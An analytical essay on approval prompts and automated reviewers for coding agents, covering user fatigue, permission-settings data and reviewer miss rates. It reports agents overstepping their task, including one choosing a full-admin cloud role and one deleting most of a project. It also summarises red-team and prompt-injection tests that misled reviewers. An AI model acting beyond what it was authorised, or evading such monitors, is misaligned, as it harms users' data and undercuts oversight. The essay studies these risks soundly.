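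Plans seem to get a very different response. Anthropic treats the 39% rejection rate for plans, against 3% for single requests, as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. It does show that users are willing to say no to the agent. However, a plan covers many steps, and the user can reject it because of any one of them. If users objected to each step independently with a probability of 3%, the chance that they would reject a plan with n steps is:

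1 − 0.97ⁿ

If objections to each step were independent, the chance of a user objecting to at least one would reach 39% at about 16 steps. Users could therefore reject 39% of plans without judging each step more strictly than a single prompt. In practice, objections are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration. To find out whether people catch more mistakes in plans, researchers would have to plant mistakes in them.

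### Careful developers also approve without looking

Surveys also provide evidence about ordinary use, though they depend on people reporting their habits honestly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share was highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

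General carefulness explained little of this. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. A developer can reasonably care more about the code, which stays in the project, than about the commands an agent runs while writing it, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

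Developers who knew about the risks did not check more closely either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained. It may partly arise because people who approve things without looking have more chances to see something go wrong. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect developers to check more closely after training that only tells them agents can be dangerous.

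Developers who inspect diffs, which show a file before and after a change, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close checking, including destructive commands and access to secrets. These developers may be more careful in general, but the overall measure of careful code review showed no such link. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

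The survey has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and suspicious ones. Approving something "without close review" also doesn't necessarily mean approving a mistake, since some requests need only a glance.

Review can also fail because the agent never asks for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of accidents involving agents and file systems, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Better prompts might have helped most directly in the 31 cases where a prompt hid the effect of a command. These counts don't show how often prompts work, because people rarely report accidents they avoided by reading a prompt and clicking no.

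### What earlier research on warnings found

Researchers studied similar problems long before AI agents existed, mainly with web browsers and hospital software. This evidence is about different products, but it helps explain why people might ignore a permission prompt, and it includes some clear successes.

Habituation can set in quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in visual processing regions dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning and kept falling with further repetition. It fell less when the warning looked different each time.

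Brain activity is an indirect measure of whether people act on a warning, so Vance and colleagues also looked at behaviour in a later paper, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about what the apps could access. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was smaller for those whose warnings varied in appearance. A separate part of the study tracked people over a working week and found that their attention partly recovered between days. If the same is true of prompts from coding agents, users might pay more attention to the first ones of the morning than to the last ones of the afternoon.

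Clinicians face repeated interruptions too. Hospital software warns them when a prescription might interact badly with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. As with approval rates, a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are missing mistakes. A doctor can reasonably override an alert about a combination that the patient has taken safely for years. In a 2014 study of a sample of overridden alerts in outpatient care, Karen Nanji and colleagues judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

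The best counter-evidence comes from browsers. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. When a browser warned that a site contained malicious software or was trying to steal passwords, users continued to the site only about a tenth of the time in Firefox and a quarter of the time in Chrome. These were real users on their own computers, so in that respect the result is stronger than that of Anthropic's experiment.

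Users paid less attention to warnings about a site's faulty security certificate, continuing past 33% of them in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The browsers differed in the wording and appearance of the warning, the number of clicks needed to continue, and whether they remembered a user's earlier decision. The gap therefore can't be attributed to any one feature, but it does show that how often users heed warnings can change.

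Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) found something similar when they compared two hospitals whose software drew on the same list of drug interactions. One hospital ranked its alerts by severity and displayed each level differently, while the other displayed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted only 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital, but that was nearly three times the 10% accepted at the second.

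A coding agent set to ask before every command interrupts the user for harmless commands as well as dangerous ones. If 0.5% of commands are dangerous, 199 of every 200 prompts are for harmless ones. Browser malware warnings, by contrast, are rare and usually right, because they appear only after the browser's software has found signs of danger. Permission prompts are probably more like certificate warnings, many of which appeared on legitimate sites with badly configured certificates, so users learned to expect false alarms.

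If an agent asked only about doubtful actions, its prompts would be more like malware warnings. Yan's study tested a small version of this with one group of 44 people. A model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who answered all 18 prompts. Removing the harmless prompts did not help here, although 18 prompts in a couple of minutes is probably too few to cause much fatigue. Anthropic's testers had their lowest catch rate after 50 or more prompts.

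## Who changes the permission settings, and in which direction?

Permission prompts can only protect users who leave them on. Most coding agents let users turn prompts off, either for one kind of command or for everything. Figures from Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI suggest that a large share of users do this, and a separate collection of settings files suggests that few add restrictions.

### How many users loosen the settings

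Anthropic examined the settings of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. Of these users, 49.5% had created at least one rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule such as `python:*`, which covers any Python program. Such a rule allows almost anything in practice, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

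It isn't entirely clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. The first reading seems more natural, and it would mean that nearly everyone who created a rule had a very broad one. On the second reading, about 24% of all users had a very broad rule.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used "bypass" mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. In this figure, someone who once stopped the prompts for a project's test command counts the same as someone who turned off every prompt.

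Users started 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode, which is a better measure of how often people work without prompts. Some of these sessions may have been fairly safe, because Anthropic's documentation tells users to choose bypass mode only in isolated environments, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer. The published figures don't show how many users followed this advice.

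The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Part of this growth may be because a saved rule stays in place until someone removes it, so a person who creates one in a hurry still counts as having one months later.

Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of interactive command-line sessions in Amazon's Kiro during one week started with `trust-all-tools`, a setting that turns off approvals. This is about half of Anthropic's figure, but the products have different users and request approval at different points, so the gap is weak evidence of which company's users are more careful.

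Some OpenAI employees set overly broad permission rules for Codex, the company's coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex in its unrestricted mode. OpenAI's employees presumably know more than most people about the risks of agents, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main explanation.

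All three companies published these figures in articles promoting an automated reviewer as an alternative to manual approval, so they had a reason to choose numbers that make manual approval look bad. However, the figures come from settings and usage logs, which are harder to distort than opinions, and they agree in direction.

### Very few users tighten them

The best evidence on direction comes from outside the AI companies. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. Rules that allowed actions without asking were much more common:

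| Command allowed without asking | What it can do | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, and run other commands on the results | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Delete files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download from, or upload to, any web address | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Send code to a shared server | 19.7% |
| `python` | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| `node` | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
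| `bash` | Run any shell command | 2.6% |

These files are not a representative sample. Developers normally keep them private, so the people who published theirs may be less careful than average. Claude Code also saves a rule to these files when someone clicks "Yes, and don't ask again", while a developer who writes prohibitions by hand may put them in another file that covers a whole team or all of their projects. The 1.1% is therefore probably too low for developers in general, but it would have to be about 20 times higher to match the share of files that allowed deletion.

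The design of the prompt may explain part of the imbalance. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the user chooses from four options before the agent runs a project's tests: yes, yes and don't ask again for this kind of command, yes and switch to auto mode, or no. Choosing the second option takes no longer than a plain yes, and the rule it creates applies to every later session in that project. The prompt has no option for "never do this" or "always ask me about this". Users have to open a menu or edit a settings file to create those rules.

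When Kiro's reviewer has repeatedly blocked a command, a new prompt offers to create either an allow rule or a deny rule. If Anthropic tried the same thing, the change in the number of deny rules would give some idea of how much the missing deny option matters.

Developers say they are more restrictive than the settings files suggest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% said they restrict what agents can access, and 63% said they require approval or warnings before risky actions. But many products require approval by default, so some of the 63% may never have changed a setting. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of practitioners said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

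Interviews give a few examples of people who do tighten their settings. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others spent a lot of time configuring agents before giving them any work.

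### Why developers stop wanting to be asked

The most common complaint is the number of prompts. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that answering one "every 10 seconds" defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster. This practitioner sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Another said it was impossible to go through all the prompts. One Kiro user complained that constant approvals kill "momentum" during long tasks, and an Amazon employee counted 15 requests for basic operations, such as listing files, in one short test.

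Keeping an agent inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely, reduces the number of permission prompts but still leaves many. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have required a person's approval in manual mode. Agents can take hundreds of actions in a session, so even 7% is a lot of interruptions.

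Users also give up permission prompts more easily when the prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a Codex prompt for replacing one word in one file. The user had to approve a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. One option was to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part that edits the file. A user who chose it to get past this prompt would also lose the prompts for similar edits to other files.

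Deadlines make people less patient with reviewing code and permission requests. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver something and deciding "I'm not going to read anything". This person would let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Another interviewee approved requests without much thought when in a rush.

In the survey, 31.8% of respondents said they pay less attention after an agent has performed reliably several times, and 57.0% said that trusting a tool or its vendor made them readier to approve requests. This can be reasonable, since a good record is evidence that the agent makes few mistakes. But running tests correctly a hundred times doesn't show that an agent can safely delete old files, and a broad permission rule may allow both.

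Some developers loosen the settings only where they think little can go wrong. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on a sandbox or another controlled environment. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study was happy to let an agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. Another, who was working on software that other teams depended on, read and approved every line.

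The danger is that a changed setting can stay in effect after the user no longer needs it. In one of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These motives also make it hard to know what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a product shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. The same presumably applies to many clicks on "don't ask again". But most of the survey questions were about attention to prompts, so they give only indirect evidence of why people change the settings.

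### What it costs to keep the prompts

Unlike a pension default, a default of asking takes effort to keep and very little to leave. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each:

100 × 5 seconds = 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes a day

Over a year of 230 working days, this adds up to about 32 hours, or four working days. If turning the prompts off takes one minute, the developer recovers that time after 12 prompts. The numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, since even with ten prompts a day the developer would recover the minute by the second day.

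Approval prompts probably burden users more through delays and interruptions than through the time spent clicking. An agent that stops for approval while its user is at lunch does nothing until the user comes back, so a five-second decision can cause an hour's delay. Someone running several agents at once may have to keep switching between them.

Spending four working days a year on permission prompts could still be worthwhile if it avoids a disaster. For a developer who catches every dangerous command, the prompts justify that time if they prevent one accident a year that would take four days to repair. A developer who catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would have to face about seven such accidents a year for the prompts to prevent one. People who have stopped reading prompts therefore lose little protection by turning them off, even though they might have gained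 a lot by reading them.

Prompts also keep giving people opportunities to leave the default. A pension plan might remind employees of their options once a year, but a Claude Code prompt often includes an option to stop similar prompts. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a user picks this option at any given prompt. The chance of having picked it at least once after n prompts is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

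At 100 prompts a day, this reaches about 86% after 20 working days. Real users don't choose this randomly, and some will never pick the option, but a small temptation can have a large effect when people face it thousands of times. After they pick it, they see no more prompts that could remind them that the setting can be changed back.

This may be why people seem to like prompts more in theory than in use. In the study of agent overreach, Yan had one group of 35 participants set rules for the agent before supervising it. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They hadn't yet seen any prompts from the agent, and they had to answer only about 11 during the simulated day. Claude Code users who loosened their settings had usually seen many more.

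Yan's participants who chose to be asked for permission still didn't refuse much. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time.

### Less vigilance, or a different kind of oversight?

People who turn off prompts can still supervise an agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that experienced users do this. It compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, all of whom signed up after 19 September 2025.

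| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It sees the extra interruptions as a sign of "active monitoring". But experienced users may instead be paying less attention to the agent and interrupting more for other reasons.

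The data fit both explanations. A user with prompts on can stop the agent by clicking no, but a user with prompts off has to interrupt it. Some of the additional interruptions may therefore be objections that users would otherwise have made by clicking no. Turns may also be longer when the agent doesn't have to wait for approval. For example, someone who interrupts 5% of ten-step turns stops the agent once every 200 steps, while someone who interrupts 9% of twenty-step turns does so once every 222 steps.

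The two trends may not come from the same sessions. If experienced users had prompts on for 60% of their turns and interrupted 15% of those turns, their overall interruption rate would be 9% even with no interruptions in auto-approved sessions. This is an extreme case, but it is consistent with Anthropic's averages.

People interrupt agents only partly because of mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

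We also can't be sure that experience changed anyone's behaviour. The article appeared about five months after the earliest of these users signed up, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Following the same people over time would separate an existing preference from the effect of experience.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that staff became less careful. Likewise, more interruptions elsewhere aren't necessarily a sign that people are watching more closely.

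Evidence from developers is mixed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But Dhanorkar and colleagues found that their participants "rarely" monitored agents in real time and mainly reviewed the finished work. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because participants gave agents small, quick tasks. The finding may apply less to the longer tasks that people give agents now.

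Wu and colleagues also tested whether developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other forms of oversight. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review. They found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. This counts against the idea that people carefully exchange one form of oversight for another, although the survey didn't test whether developers who gave more autonomy also watched the agents more closely.

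When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene, 65% chose the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, while 34% chose the agent being about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching the agent works better for the first problem, because a bad approach usually takes a while to carry out, whereas a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the file-damage reports where it could establish when they became aware of it. Users permanently lost at least some data in 40% of the reports where it could establish whether the harm could be undone. The two figures cover different subsets of the reports, and people are more likely to report damage that they noticed and couldn't easily fix. Still, users who noticed the damage quickly often couldn't fully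 undo it.

Experienced users probably still oversee the assistant, but many seem to do so by steering the work and checking the final result instead of approving each step. For ordinary coding mistakes, this may work as well as step-by-step approval, or better. But it is a poor substitute for a permission prompt that someone reads before a quick, irreversible action.

### Users who leave the setting alone

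The same figures show that many people keep the default, at least for a while. In June 2026, 38% of Claude Code's command-line users had neither used bypass mode nor clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. About 87% of Kiro sessions started without `trust-all-tools`. Even among Anthropic's most experienced users, more than half of sessions didn't use full auto-approve.

One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants is a rare documented example of someone who doesn't change the settings. This developer had seen videos about customising the agent but hadn't looked into it much, and used the mode the product started in. Another participant had no say because a different team had set up the agent. Claude Code also lets administrators disable bypass mode across an organisation, so some people who keep the prompts may have no choice.

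Some of the 38% who kept the prompts on may have started using Claude Code only the week before and not yet become annoyed. Others may have switched to auto mode, which was already an option, and had few prompts left to answer. Usage data can't distinguish these people from those who keep the prompts because they value them. People who keep the prompts on also may not read them.

The figures also don't measure how much the default matters, because all of these users started with prompts on. We know roughly how many turned them off, but not how many would have turned them on if they had started off. Developers may also be unusually willing to change settings. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 27% said they usually used their tool's default AI model. Office workers who use an assistant for email or refunds might leave the prompts on for longer, but these studies didn't include them.

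## What happens when automatic approval becomes the default?

In August 2026, Claude Code's default changed from permission prompts to an automated reviewer. The change could reveal a lot about how much a permission default matters, but the figures Anthropic published with its announcement all come from before the switch.

### From optional preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described asking for approval before every file change and command as "a safe default" and recommended using the new mode in isolated environments. Five months later, auto mode was the default for most individual users.

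| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| March | Optional, on the Team plan first; off by default in the desktop app |
| Early June | Optional for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late September | Default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan |
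| Late October | Due to become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

The June extension appears in Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), a digest of new features. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise plan customers, API customers and users of the three cloud providers to give administrators time to review it.

That lasted about six weeks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Auto Mode* dates version 2.1.278 to 19 September, and *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default on 28 September, so the default changed for business customers between those dates. In October, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default in the other Claude apps.

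Ganglani (2026) complains in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that Anthropic made the change "quietly". This is unfair to the August stage, which Anthropic announced a week ahead and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on the day it took effect. The complaint fits the September stage a little better, because Anthropic had said that business customers would follow within about a month, without giving a date.

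### Who moved and who stayed

People who had never saved a default mode got a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. People who had saved a different default could get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic did not change "pinned" defaults, including those an administrator had set for a team.

Respecting saved settings preserved bypass mode more reliably than manual approval. Manual approval was the built-in mode, so developers who valued the prompts had little reason to save it as a preference, and those who hadn't saved it were switched automatically to the new default. Developers who had saved bypass mode kept it unless they agreed to change.

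In March, Anthropic said auto mode was meant for people who skip permission checks and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort. The new default therefore missed some people who had a lot to gain from auto mode, and it switched some who had little to gain because they read prompts carefully. It also switched everyone who had been approving prompts without reading them, probably a much larger group than the careful readers.

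Auto mode increased review for users with very broad approval rules such as `python:*`, which nearly half of command-line users appear to have had in June. Claude Code ignores these rules while a session is in auto mode, so commands they used to let through unchecked now go to the reviewer.

In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) says he had moved all his own work to auto mode in June. He still objects to equating that decision with the new default. He switched the mode on knowing what it did and accepted the blame if it went wrong, but a default also covers "everyone who never thought about it".

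### What replaces the prompt

In auto mode, Claude Code lets routine actions through without review, such as reading files and editing the project's own files. Developers can normally undo these edits using the project's saved history. Most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, go to the reviewer, which judges what the action would do and whether the user authorised it.

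The reviewer first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

In one incident that Anthropic reports from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewer noticed the mismatch. A person who had just asked for billing access could easily have approved the command, since the only sign of trouble was the name of the role.

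In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning it changes who answers the request but does not expand what the agent may do without asking. A user or administrator can choose this setting.

Of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 were outside the sandbox and went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users faced three requests instead of 720.

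By late April, most of the Codex desktop app's usage inside OpenAI came from auto-review. This suggests an automatic reviewer can become popular without being the default. However, usage was measured in tokens, the units of text a model processes, so a few people running agents for hours could account for much of it.

Users can still overrule the reviewer, though it takes some effort. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the request goes back to the reviewer, which may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, telling the agent that an action is fine clears some blocks. For the others, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

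With so few prompts, users are also more likely to be away from the screen when one appears, so what a product does when nobody answers matters. In auto mode, if the agent tries to delete something like the user's whole home folder, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if time runs out. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticises a July release in which Claude could carry on if the user didn't answer its request for direction within 60 seconds, and says the documentation was updated only afterwards.

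### How often the reviewers are wrong

The most realistic test of Claude Code's reviewer, which Anthropic ran in March, included only 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewer missed about nine of them (17%), and with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions (0.4%).

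Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it had been flagged later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to notice. It also doesn't allow a fair comparison with people, because employees had already caught every action they refused.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. A request to tidy something up, for example, doesn't necessarily cover doing it irreversibly. Users have an advantage in judging consent because they know what they meant, while the reviewer has to infer it.

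| Test of an automated reviewer | Cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: real overreaching actions (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Claude Code: synthetic attempts to leak data (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: synthetic attacks, after improvements (August) | Not reported | 7% |
| Codex: synthetic overreaching actions (April) | Not reported | 9.7% |

OpenAI's figure means that 90.3% of the test cases were caught. The cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, but they may be easier to recognise than real ones because OpenAI constructed them. Anthropic's reviewer missed real overreach at three times the rate it missed synthetic data leaks, although the two tests also involved different kinds of action. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers misled it.

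The 7% miss rate comes from a two-week project with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that designed attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. The rate was 12% before Anthropic made changes. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Another August result is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, and on average only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

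The same attacks succeeded against Codex 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with auto-review, although the sandbox may account for some of the reduction. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

Companies have to trade missed dangers against false alarms. In March, the quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the real overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Users who keep the default get the balance Anthropic chose, though a company that handles medical records might prefer a different one.

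A reviewer that blocks things isn't necessarily preventing harm. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and each action is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session with n actions is:

1 − 0.996ⁿ

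This reaches 10% at about 26 actions, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure in sessions of ordinary length. To know whether the blocks were useful, someone would have to check what the agent was about to do.

### Did auto mode reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session twice from 0 to 10, once for the severity of any harm and once for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

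Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

This was not a randomised test, because auto mode was still optional and users picked their own mode. Some pick manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious accidents even if people and the reviewer were equally good at stopping them.

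Looking only at flagged sessions creates a separate problem, because the result depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which ended in serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automatic ones, even though the true rate was the same in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined or what share of each mode's sessions it had flagged.

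Some of the bias may go the other way. Sessions in auto mode probably run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage. A per-action comparison could therefore favour auto mode by more than the per-session one does.

The result is what we would expect if the reviewer stops more harm than typical users do, but the size of the gap is not a reliable estimate of how much more. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by randomly assigning half of new accounts to start in each mode. It may also learn something by comparing how the rate of harm changed on each plan after 14 August, during the weeks when Team customers had the new default and Enterprise customers still had the old one.

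### Is the reviewer a good replacement for the user?

The main argument for the new default is based on how people behave when they face many prompts. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did, and many users had already turned off prompts for broad groups of commands. For someone who approves every command without reading it, even a reviewer that misses 17% of overreaching actions is a large improvement.

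To do better than that reviewer, a user has to consistently catch more than 83% of overreaching actions. Even in Yan's study and Wauters's game, where people had more reason to look for problems, they caught no more than about two thirds. The comparison is rough because these studies used different actions, but it suggests that few people would do better than the reviewer over a long working day. Some would, and Anthropic accepts in its March account that auto mode is arguably worse for them.

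Prompts also show people what the agent is doing, a benefit that a catch rate for dangerous actions doesn't measure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, nearly twice as many developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task as because it is about to do something destructive. The reviewer mainly targets destructive actions and those that reach outside the user's environment, so it is much less useful when an agent is building the wrong feature without doing anything dangerous.

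Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. Vorwerck says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Users can still watch Claude work, but they have fewer reasons to look at the screen, so a misunderstanding can go further before anyone corrects it.

This matters more as auto mode spreads beyond programming. The support worker's $180 refund for a $60 kettle is an ordinary action with the wrong amount. A reviewer that looks for mass deletions and leaked passwords could let it through, while one that compares the refund with the customer's complaint might stop it. Anthropic says the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code, so they don't measure how well the reviewer handles email, documents or refunds in the other apps.

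The new default also gives the vendor more say over what counts as acceptable. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the version the whole team shares, as an action the reviewer blocked by default. Its current documentation lists this as allowed by default, with exceptions for sensitive content and for other branches that publish software. There may be good reasons for the change, since many teams protect their main branch in other ways. Other default rules have become stricter. But a team that relied on the March rule and never wrote its own now has a different policy.

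Both companies benefit commercially from longer sessions with fewer interruptions. Anthropic says that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours, and customers who pay by usage pay more when the agent does more. Anthropic also advertises that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users had chosen auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, and someone still has to review the extra code. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar argument about productivity, writing that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes".

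These commercial interests don't make the safety figures wrong. Anthropic published the unflattering 17%, and when it announced the new default, it stopped charging individual and Team users for the reviewer's extra processing. A well-publicised accident would also be bad for business. The commercial pressure is clearer in Anthropic's choice of comparison. In March, it measured auto mode against both skipping permissions and careful manual approval, but in August it used "an average user clicking through prompts" as the comparison. The reviewer had improved by then, but the August article gives no new miss rate for real overreaching actions.

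The new default also makes it harder to follow Anthropic's own advice to review high-stakes changes by hand. Under the old default, a prompt appeared for such changes unless the user had turned it off. Now the user has to recognise the risk beforehand and switch modes to review them.

The people in Vorwerck's customer stories do opt in. Besides the engineer at Gusto, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro switches back to manual approval before the agent sends reviews of other people's code. A manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. But these are experienced staff at companies that Anthropic chose to feature, and a new user who has never opened the settings is much less likely to do the same.

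In Claude Code, an administrator can use an "ask" rule to bring back the permission prompt for a chosen type of command, even in auto mode. For instance, a company could require a person's approval for every production release and leave the rest to the automatic reviewer. Its developers would then see few enough prompts that they might read them.

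## Does it matter whether the AI gives its answer first?

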